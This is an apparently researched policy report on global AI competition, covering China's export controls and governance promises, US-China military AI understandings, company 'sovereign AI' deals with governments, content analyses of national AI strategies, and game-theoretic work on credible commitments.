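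The strongest evidence against China's promise is how it has treated exports that other countries can't easily get elsewhere. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in making chips and many other goods. It said it would decide case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. It suspended the rules a month later under a trade truce with the United States.

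China could fairly say its rare-earth rules were a response to American controls, but they applied to companies in countries that had done nothing to China. They are also hard to reconcile with its opposition to "unilateral coercive measures". At the 2026 conference Xi warned against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, yet China justified the rare-earth rules on national security grounds. This episode may be the closest precedent for how China would use a decisive advantage. China used its strong position over others to bargain, and eased the rules when it got something in return.

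### Trump, Xi and human control

China's dealings with the United States in 2026 were mostly about preventing accidents. Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and a fourth meeting was due in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

In September the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but according to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the Express Tribune reported.

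That matters more for the November understanding about military AI, which Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes him giving three versions of it:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions";
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

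These versions would permit very different things. If a general approved an offensive and an AI system picked 400 targets over the following week, the third version would allow it because a person launched the operation, whereas the first would require a person to take part in choosing every target. A Chinese text in Xi's own terms would be more useful than Bessent's paraphrase, because nobody can hold Beijing to an American official's wording.

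Even the strictest version of the understanding would limit how a state fights but not its goals. A government with a decisive advantage could keep a human in every decision and still conquer its neighbours. The understanding also doesn't limit who leads in AI. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

The new understanding might still prevent a war that nobody chose, for example if two automated systems misread each other. It covers much more than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a person weighed a decision or just pressed a key, and Bessent didn't describe any way to check.

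Neither China nor the United States has favoured more detailed rules. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed 20 non-binding principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI weapons, testing, and clear chains of command. Neither China nor the United States signed, according to InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026). The Dutch defence minister called the problem a prisoner's dilemma: governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their opponents remain free. China's refusal is hard to reconcile with its advice that major countries be prudent.

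### Why China might promise this

China may mean what it says about equal access to AI. Xiao (2026), who teaches at Tsinghua University, wrote *China's vision for global AI governance* for the state broadcaster CGTN. She sees the three initiatives as a steady move from principles to practical cooperation, and argues that many poor countries need uses in health and farming more urgently than debates about frontier models. China's record partly supports her. It has favoured open-source AI since 2017, and its organisation is open to every state and offers each an equal vote. Yao also warns that cooperation shouldn't create "new forms of technological dependency". China has faced export controls for years and may sincerely dislike them.

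China would also make these promises if its only motive were that it is behind in AI. A state short of the best chips gains from open technology and free trade in hardware, and nearly every barrier China condemns is one that hurts China. If this is the motive, the promises should last only until China catches up. The rare-earth rules fit this explanation well, because China was ahead in rare earths and restricted access to them, as Washington does with technology it leads in. The explanation fits less well with Chinese companies giving capable models to Kenya and Laos, since China is already ahead of both, though perhaps the companies did so only as a by-product of competing with American companies.

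Several Western observers, like Anthropic in its warning about cheap Chinese data centres, think China's main aim is influence in the developing world. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects WAICO to normalise state control of information as officials attend its courses and take its standards home. Blablová thinks WAICO could give China a standing group of supporters at the UN and new customers for Chinese AI. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Chips, cloud services and technical standards, which China also offers, are better tools for creating dependence than open weights, because users can keep an open-weight model and drop its supplier.

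These motives can coexist, but China's lag in AI and its desire for influence probably explain more of its record than principle does. Its rare-earth rules are hard to reconcile with a sincere belief in open supply chains, and are what one would expect from a state that objects to coercion mainly when it is the target. This judgement rests heavily on one episode in a trade war, so it could easily change.

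The clearest test would come if a Chinese company built the best model in the world. If China believes in equal access, it should let the company publish the weights, as before. If it supported openness only because it was behind, it would probably call the model sensitive and block its release. A government mainly after influence might prefer something in between, such as cheap access for friendly countries on Chinese servers. However, other countries would learn the result only after China was ahead.

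WAICO will provide earlier evidence, such as whether course places and weather systems also go to countries that stay outside it or recognise Taiwan, whether members learn to run their AI on anyone's chips or only on Chinese ones, and whether China carries out a council decision it voted against.

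## Company offers of sovereign AI to governments

American AI companies mostly offer governments a service that runs on the company's closed models, sometimes from a data centre in the buyer's own country. Sellers and buyers often call this sovereign AI. A government that buys it can usually decide where to keep its data and which of its offices use the system. But the seller keeps the model, whereas a Malaysian company that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can keep running them whatever the Chinese government later decides. The US government can also stop the supply of chips.

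### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI (2025) proposed to help partner governments build data centres in their own countries, give their citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and set up a national fund for start-ups, using both local money and OpenAI's. The company would work "in coordination with the US government" and wanted 10 projects in the first phase. OpenAI and each government would share the costs on terms that varied by country, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*.

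Partners would also invest in Stargate's expansion elsewhere, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". The investment might earn a good return, giving the partner a share of the gains from AI outside its borders. But a country that wants its own AI would also be helping to pay for the lead that makes it dependent on American companies.

The agreements that followed vary a lot in size. The first, with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), involves one of the largest data centres outside the United States. OpenAI focused on bringing AI into secondary schools in Greece, and combined training, support for local companies and new infrastructure in Australia, according to El Español's *OpenAI y Chile firman un acuerdo* (2026). OpenAI also announced partnerships in Norway, Britain, Germany and South Korea in 2025.

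Chile's agreement with OpenAI, signed in November 2026, shows how little a government can get under the same brand. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as non-binding, with no investment and the details still to come. A committee will meet monthly at first to choose which public bodies use AI and for what, and will judge success by how much time people save and how satisfied they are, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026). Ximena Lincolao, the science minister, told reporters that Chile wanted to help shape the new technological era as well as take part in it. The agreement gives Chile a useful say in how its own ministries use AI, but no influence over the models OpenAI builds.

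### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster, the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, which is planned to hold up to 5 gigawatts of data centres, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). People often confuse the two, and sources disagree about which one the reported $30 billion would pay for. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gives it as the price of the 5-gigawatt project, whereas The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report, gives it as the price of the 1-gigawatt cluster. The 1-gigawatt cluster is more plausible, since OpenAI's American sites cost at least that much per gigawatt.

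G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The company pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Converge Digest adds that Nvidia supplies the AI systems, Cisco supplies the networking, and SoftBank backs the project. The UAE therefore owns much of the infrastructure that would be hard to move, while American companies run the computers.

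The New Arab reported that the first 200 megawatts will probably hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the full gigawatt might hold half a million. In December 2025, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, expected this first part to be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). In late October 2026, The National still expected it before the end of the year but said it was unclear how far the work had got. Apparently none of the capacity was running by then, seventeen months after the announcement.

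War explains some of the uncertainty. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Four people told Reuters that the campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Emirati officials have also considered putting some buildings underground. G42 said work was going as planned. A domestic data centre may protect a country from a foreign court order, but it is also a valuable target on the country's own territory.

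#### What the UAE gave and what it may use

The United States had earlier restricted chip sales to the UAE because of its ties to China. In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. It gave up its most obvious alternative supplier and best source of leverage. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, presented this as a virtue. In May 2026 he said, "We are not hedging," and announced that the first chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

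The American approval is also conditional, and G42's exemption from chip licensing is temporary. Since November, chips for the UAE have needed a licence unless every party to the sale is on a preapproved list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

It is less clear who may use the chips. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. UAE Preferred, a website whose publisher is hard to identify, describes the data center site as dedicated to American companies. Both could be true if American companies control the chips and Emirati customers buy the services that run on them. A preliminary agreement that Reuters described in May 2025 would have worked roughly this way, giving G42 a fifth of the UAE's imported chips and American companies the rest.

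In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI, covering government services, energy, investment and education. The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models on computers in the UAE. The government also began turning regulations into a form that AI can read, but The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that the only pilot is for food imports and that officials keep the final decision.

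OpenAI promised UAE residents less than some headlines implied. Its *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which does not necessarily mean that anyone would stop paying for it. IEEE ComSoc, however, reported that an enhanced version would be free.

Qatar later got somewhat better terms for its own company. Under a deal announced on 23 November 2026, it may receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. QAI's share, a third of the total, is twice the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like Qatar by default. The Commerce Department will monitor physical and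 remote access to the chips and checks on customers, so even QAI can't freely choose who uses its chips.

### The American AI Exports Program

The deals with the UAE and Qatar took direct bargaining between governments. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created with Executive Order 14320 in July 2025, is meant to make such sales routine. (Its official name now has "SI" in place of "AI".) Companies form a consortium under a lead company, the "anchor", and propose a package with five layers:

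- chips, servers and related infrastructure
- systems for moving and labelling data
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular fields, such as health or education

Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* describes a program in which the US commerce secretary chooses export packages after consulting other departments. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and foreign companies may join unless they are Chinese. Applicants must name a target market, identify foreign competitors there, and explain how the sale would advance American interests. A proposal is stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose Chinese technology. The buyer's interests are not among the criteria, though a package that ignored them would probably be hard to sell.

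The companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline in June 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department approved 33 consortia, led by 19 companies (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). The department's new restrictions on chips for five countries took effect three days later. American diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu", and chosen sellers get faster export reviews, introductions to foreign governments and priority referrals for federal loans (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

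Approval brings government support but no contract, so to date the programme has mostly produced a list of approved offers. OpenAI, one of the anchors, presented its Chilean partnership as supported by the programme, but that agreement doesn't commit Chile to buying anything.

A buyer's control would depend on what it orders. Salesforce's package combines its own and other companies' models with a cloud system that Stan describes as running on US infrastructure. A ministry that bought it would get useful software but little sovereignty. A second route, which opened to applicants on 30 November, covers single deals and requires only the layers the customer wants. This is better for a buyer that already has its own data centre or models. Replacing one layer is much easier than replacing five that one consortium designed to work together.

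### Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral

Anthropic's agreements with governments look more like Chile's than the UAE's. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum with Britain on using AI in public services, and that November it began a pilot that gave teachers in Iceland access to its model, Claude. A government with such an agreement can choose where to use Claude and can stop using it, but Anthropic keeps the model's weights and decides when to change or retire a version.

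Microsoft has gone further to address the danger of a sudden cut-off. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. He said Microsoft would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could legally use if the company lost in court. This promise is better than most in this field because it covers what happens if the supplier fails, and a customer with a contract could sue over it. But Smith did not mention the weights of AI models, and a cloud service without its best models would be much less useful.

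Microsoft also can't promise to disobey American law. In June 2025 a French senator asked the legal director of Microsoft France, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he couldn't, but added that this had never happened. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from an American company even if the company stores it abroad, so the location of a data centre matters less than many buyers assume.

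Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models and will install others on a customer's own servers. No American court could order Mistral to turn off a model that a government had downloaded, though Mistral's customers still mostly need Nvidia chips. OpenAI also published two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept the weights of its more capable models private.

A simple test of these arrangements is what the partner would still have if the supplier or Washington ended the arrangement tomorrow.

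| Arrangement | Access | Gains | Control the partner has | Left after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI's models for agencies and companies | Returns on Emirati investment | Land, power and buildings | Buildings, Emirati models, perhaps the chips |
| Qatar's chip deal | Up to 300,000 chips on its territory | QAI's profits, if any | QAI's chips, under American security terms | QAI's chips, without new supplies |
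| OpenAI in Chile; Anthropic in Britain and Iceland | Training and use of the companies' tools | No share of the supplier's profits | Choice of uses | Trained staff |
| American export packages | Some or all of the five layers | No share of the supplier's profits | Depends on the contract | Any hardware the buyer owns |
| Microsoft in Europe | Cloud and AI services | No share of the supplier's profits | A contractual promise to resist suspension | Backup code |
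| Mistral's open weights | The model itself | No share of the supplier's profits | Freedom to host and alter it | The model |

Every arrangement gives the partner government access to AI. The partner gains mainly from what it does with the AI or from what it has invested. The companies offer governments control over how AI is used in their own countries, but no partner gets a vote on what the supplier trains or whom else it supplies.

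### Who got the restricted models of 2026

Offering ChatGPT to governments is weak evidence of a company's willingness to share AI, because OpenAI wants to sell ChatGPT to everyone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back more dangerous technology. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations. The release was part of Project Glasswing, which was meant to get important software repaired before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic chose the launch partners, which were nearly all American companies.

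In September OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it planned to widen access over time.

Britain is the clearest case of an allied government getting early access. Its AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. This let British officials learn what the model could do, and perhaps warn their own agencies. But being allowed to test a model doesn't entitle a government to use it to defend its health service, and OpenAI had no legal duty to permit either. The May 2025 offer gives partner countries no right to restricted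 models, so even a partner that had paid for a data centre would have had to ask for access.

The US government can also decide whether other governments keep access to a model. In June 2026 it froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export order, and US allies had no say. A government could have a contract, a data centre and a willing supplier, and still lose a model because Washington objected.

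There are decent reasons to restrict access to such models. Each new holder increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse them, and attackers can use them to find software flaws just as defenders can. Still, the holders decided which countries' software would be repaired first. A company with a decisive advantage would face the same choice with much more at stake, and these offers would give its partners no more right to be consulted.

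### Democratic terms or dependence

The companies argue that countries will depend on somebody's AI anyway. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that OpenAI had a "window" to influence the choice. OpenAI defines democratic AI partly as AI that people can direct as they choose and that governments can't use to "amass control". If Chile can't afford a frontier model of its own, an American supplier bound by courts and watched by a free press may well be safer than a Chinese one.

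OpenAI's choice of first partner weakens this argument. The UAE is a federation of monarchies where political parties are illegal, yet OpenAI described the partnership as "rooted in democratic values" and part of a "democratically powered AI network". OpenAI's usual rules of use still apply there, and checking food imports is not repression. But when OpenAI announced the deal, it named no democratic standard that the Emirati government would have to meet, so the word "democratic" seems to refer mainly to the supplier's country.

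Critics object that the offers turn allies into dependants. The American government is fairly open about wanting American technology to be hard to replace. Its strategy is partly a bet that it can win the AI race by embedding that technology deep in other countries' digital infrastructure, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026). William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said that American leadership depends on "our ability to export our AI to allies", as quoted in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that "infrastructure is destiny", which, if true, is a reason for countries to be careful about who operates theirs.

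The dependence runs both ways for now. OpenAI needs electricity, buildings and capital, which the UAE has. The UAE also hopes to be a supplier as well as a customer. It has developed its own models, including K2 Think, and its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, wants to help other countries with sovereign AI. A small country with none of these assets has much less to bargain with.

Such a country could still limit the damage cheaply by using a closed model for work that needs the best performance and keeping an open one ready, on computers it owns, for services that must not stop. The open model would be weaker, but ministries could keep paying pensions and answering citizens if a supplier withdrew, and the supplier would know this when negotiating a renewal. This backup protects against a price rise or a trade dispute. It would help much less against a supplier with a decisive advantage, because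 the country would have to worry about both losing the service and what the supplier could do to it with its AI.

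## What content analyses of national AI strategies find

Researchers use content analysis to check whether the language of a few governments and companies is typical, which a close reading of their documents can't show. They collect many documents, define categories, sort passages into them and count the passages in each. They have found that most governments with a published AI strategy want to be a leader in AI, but mean very different things by leadership.

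### How researchers turn texts into numbers

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and found that 95 had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. After excluding strategies they couldn't obtain or that weren't in English, they were left with 74 national strategies, including updated versions, and three regional ones.

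Other researchers start from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, standards and policy documents run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) used a version with 947 documents, divided into 7,893 segments. AGORA also includes company texts such as OpenAI's Charter. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), AGORA covers only documents that deal directly with AI and usually leaves out general laws that affect AI.

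AGORA's copies of documents can be incomplete. Its text of the US AI Action Plan omits the introduction, which describes a race "to achieve global dominance". A researcher who relied on that copy would miss some of the plainest language about dominance in any official American document.

The next step is a codebook, a list of categories with rules for applying them. Faveri and Bhasin drew their categories from the strategies themselves. When they found a category in a strategy, they copied the supporting words into a spreadsheet and then recorded a 1. If the category was absent, they recorded a 0. A strategy that mentions leadership once therefore counts the same as one that mentions it on every page.

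Two people applying the same codebook will sometimes disagree, so researchers often measure how far their agreement exceeds chance. A common measure is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Faveri and Bhasin don't report kappa, a measure of how much coders agree beyond chance, in their account of the coding, so it is hard to tell how much their totals depend on who did the reading. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and each finds dominance language in 10, but only 5 of those are the same passages. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, or 90% of the total. But if each had marked 10 passages at random, they would still be expected to agree on 82%, because most passages would go unmarked. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

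Software can do some of the work of content analysis. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) describes a system that finds expressions such as "AI rivalry" and "technological supremacy" in news and social media, built to track whether governments and companies were becoming more competitive. Large language models now let researchers classify far more text than people could read. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, used Google's Gemini to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each country described the other. Those documents are about the rivalry in general, not about AI strategies.

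Language models may share the same blind spots. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) compares three models with human coders on French news headlines. For "threat framing", which is probably the category closest to race language, average agreement (kappa) was 0.62 between models and 0.61 between people, but only 0.49 between models and people. A researcher who checked only the agreement between models would have missed that they coded the headlines somewhat differently from humans.

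### How common the language of leadership is

An early paper on this language, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), argued that people increasingly described AI as a race for strategic advantage, and that both this description and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners. It acknowledged that the description had some basis, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced that it wanted global leadership. But the paper is an argument about risk, so it doesn't show how common the language was.

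The nearest thing to a worldwide count is Faveri and Bhasin's.

| What the strategy contains | National strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI as a principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity as a goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader as a goal | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

About 80% of the strategies include the goal of becoming an AI leader. Counting the missing countries could change that figure, but a majority would probably still have this goal. If the 74 strategies came from 74 different countries, 21 of the 95 countries would be missing, and the share across all 95 would be between 62% (if none of the 21 wanted to be a leader) and 84% (if all of them did).

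In most of the 59 cases, "leader" seems to mean something like a successful participant in a growing industry rather than a dominant power. Very few of these countries could hope to hold a decisive AI advantage. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub, which Kenya could achieve while remaining far behind the United States and without power over anyone. Faveri and Bhasin's count also includes leadership in research and skills.

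The low figure for national security only weakly supports that reading. Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments may put military AI in separate defence strategies, which their study excluded. A study of civilian strategies would miss most of what the American and Chinese armed forces have written about AI.

### Several races with different prizes

Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), in *Talking AI into Being*, studied the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany as visions of the future that governments try to bring about. They found a "quite uniform" story in all four: AI is inevitable, it will change everything, and the nation's leaders must therefore act. But they found the futures the governments wanted "remarkably different".

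A larger comparison, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026), analysed 81 official documents that the United States, China and the EU published between 2016 and mid-2023. American officials presented their country as a leader challenged by China. They said the United States had to win the race, or at least not lose it, to keep its military superiority and its place in the world. Chinese officials wrote more about economic and social transformation. They treated the United States as the country to catch and eventually overtake, and aimed to make China an AI superpower by 2030. The EU also wanted influence, but it was content to be one leader among several, and it presented trustworthy AI as a European trademark.

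The American documents contain the clearest dominance language by the definition used here, because the United States wanted to stay ahead. China's goal of overtaking the leader is close to it. The EU's position is hard to classify because it accepts other leaders and so isn't trying to override them, but it may still want everyone to follow its rules.

Researchers have also asked whether this competition is an "arms race", and most who examined the documents think it isn't. Diehl and Lambach argued in 2022 that the competition was real but not a classic arms race. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) summarises a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. In an arms race, states mainly seek security, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the technology is a weapon. In the strategy papers, governments also wanted growth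 and status, sometimes expected to gain from cooperation, and usually treated AI as a general technology, although one Chinese document discusses "killer bee" weapons. Schmid and colleagues prefer "geopolitical innovation race", and they want politicians to drop "arms race" because the term could make escalation more likely.

Schmid and colleagues found that all three powers presented AI more as a tool of national interest than as a "superintelligence" or a common good. This fits the view that American policy is ordinary competition. It also suggests that language about sharing was already weak in strategies written for domestic purposes. But the documents they cite date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and long before the US government adopted the term "super intelligence".

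There is less evidence about change over time. Becoming an AI leader was a common goal in every year that Faveri and Bhasin covered, from 2017 to 2025, so there was no sudden turn towards leadership. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* describes a steady shift in the broader American record, from uncertainty about China's intentions to a conviction that China was a competitor or wanted to overturn the existing order. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues expect the race between the two countries to intensify, but their documents stop in mid-2023, before Donald Trump changed "leadership" to "dominance" in January 2025. Faveri and Bhasin's sample runs later, but they put all ambitions to lead in one category, so their results can't show such a change either.

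### Three sentences under two rules

A small example shows how much depends on the codebook. Take one sentence from each of three documents discussed earlier:

- In the AI Action Plan, American officials write that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them.
- In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China writes that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI".
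- In its Charter, OpenAI commits to use any influence it obtains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all", and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

A coder using a loose rule counts a sentence as language about sharing if the writer favours other people having AI or gaining from it, while a strict rule also requires the writer to promise to help bring that about.

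| Sentence from | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Dominance | Dominance |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Sharing | Neither |
| OpenAI Charter | Sharing | Sharing |

Both rules are defensible. The strict one follows the definition of sharing language used here, which requires a promise, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs doesn't promise to give anyone anything in that sentence. The loose one captures an obvious difference between the Chinese and American sentences that the strict one partly hides. Someone could choose the loose rule to argue that China is more generous than the United States, or the strict rule to argue that only OpenAI made a real commitment, without misreading the text.

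An even stricter rule might require a sentence to specify whether access, gains or control is being offered. OpenAI's sentence would then fail too, leaving no sharing language. A coder could also file the American sentence under national capability, because it doesn't mention holding anyone back.

The result depends as much on which sentence is coded as on which coding rule is used. OpenAI also writes in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which many coders would mark as mild dominance language. If they marked whole documents with ones and zeros, as Faveri and Bhasin did, they would give the Charter a 1 in both categories.

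High agreement between coders wouldn't solve this problem, because kappa measures whether coders apply a rule in the same way, not which rule is better. Two coders using the strict rule might agree on every sentence and get a kappa of 1, and so might two coders using the loose rule.

### Translation, audience, context and conduct

A single verb often distinguishes a promise from a wish, and translators don't always preserve the distinction. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of Gulf strategies, used professional translations of the Arabic documents and had them translated back to check for lost meaning. Excluding documents in other languages is cheaper but may bias the results. China writes about AI more competitively for its own readers than for foreigners, so a study limited to texts published in English would tend to understate China's interest in dominance.

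Governments write for different audiences even within one language. For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied 22 European strategies and observed three committees drafting such documents. They found that drafters deliberately wrote for both the public and officials, and that the strategies combined fear with hope to create urgency. A warning about falling behind may therefore be meant to win domestic support for a research budget, and may reveal little about how the government would treat a weaker country.

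A country's classification can depend on which document is analysed. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* sorts national strategies into four types. It puts the United States in the growth-oriented group based on the AI Action Plan, but the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in another. China and Scotland fall into the same group, so governments with very different amounts of power can write similar strategies.

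Counting words can misclassify criticism as support. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China condemns "technological monopolies", but a program that searched for words about domination might count the phrase as support for dominance. Language models handle such cases better but not perfectly. In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, all three models marked a headline about a politician's "sense of submersion" by migrants as threat framing, although the newspaper was only quoting him and the person in the headline was uncomfortable with the remark.

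Weighting words by how unusual they are can also mislead. The Gulf study multiplied a word's frequency in a document by the total number of documents, then divided by the number of documents containing that word. In a set of six strategies, a word found in only one would get six times the weight of an equally frequent word found in all six. This helps identify what is distinctive about one country, but it plays down goals that every government shares, such as leadership.

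Content analysis measures only stated intentions, however accurate the count. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which covers the strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, warns that such documents often describe ambitions beyond what governments can soon carry out. Great powers also depart from their stated positions, but for reasons other than limited capacity. Trump's officials called for unchallenged dominance and then agreed to license H200 chips for China. China restricted rare earths after condemning coercion in supply chains.

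Still, the wording can affect what governments do later. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that when governments put large sums behind their visions of AI, they help bring those futures about and make them harder to abandon. A government that has spent years building data centres and training officials to win a race may find it hard to stop once it is ahead, even if those who first wrote about winning meant little more than economic growth.

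## When a promise made before winning binds the winner

The wording of a promise may influence what its author does later, but whoever gains a decisive AI advantage will decide after winning whether to keep the promise. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in the context of wars and revolutions. They can explain fairly well why such promises fail and have found a few ways to make them last longer.

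### What a listener learns from cheap talk

Publishing a set of principles costs a company almost nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such cheap talk. A speaker knows something the listener doesn't and makes a statement about it, and the listener then acts in a way that affects both. The listener can learn from the statement only to the extent that their interests align. If their interests differ a little, the speaker can credibly give only a rough answer.

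For example, suppose a company has scored the danger of its new model from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A regulator wants one day of testing per point, and the company always wants ten days fewer. The regulator couldn't trust an exact score, because the company would understate it. But the company can credibly report whether the score is above or below 70, if the regulator responds with 85 days of testing for a score above 70 and 35 days for one below. A company with a score of 72 wants 62 days, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted 25 days fewer, the regulator could learn nothing even from this rough answer.

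Promises about a decisive AI advantage are a harder case because the speaker wants to be trusted whatever it intends. A company would benefit if the public expected it to share its gains, whether or not it planned to, so it would make the same promise either way. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extreme case, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty, is no more useful than babbling. Cheap talk works better where interests overlap. The American and Chinese governments both want to avoid an accidental war, so each has a good reason to tell the truth when it warns the other about an AI accident.

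### Tied hands and sunk costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words more convincing by attaching a cost to them. They can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty that applies only if they break their word, or *sink costs* by spending money now, whatever they do later. Microsoft tied its hands when it offered to write into contracts its promise to resist a suspension of European services, because a customer could sue over a breach. A government that builds an expensive laboratory for testing AI models sinks a cost, because it can't get the money back if it later ignores the results.

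The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and included two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, such as the cost of continuing to verify what AI systems can do. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them through its later behaviour. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable AI models.

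CSET's case studies cover military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and the release of language models. The language model study includes Anthropic, which held back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting, which is some evidence that it didn't want to start a rush. But it was a small company among strong competitors at the time, and it might behave differently if it had none.

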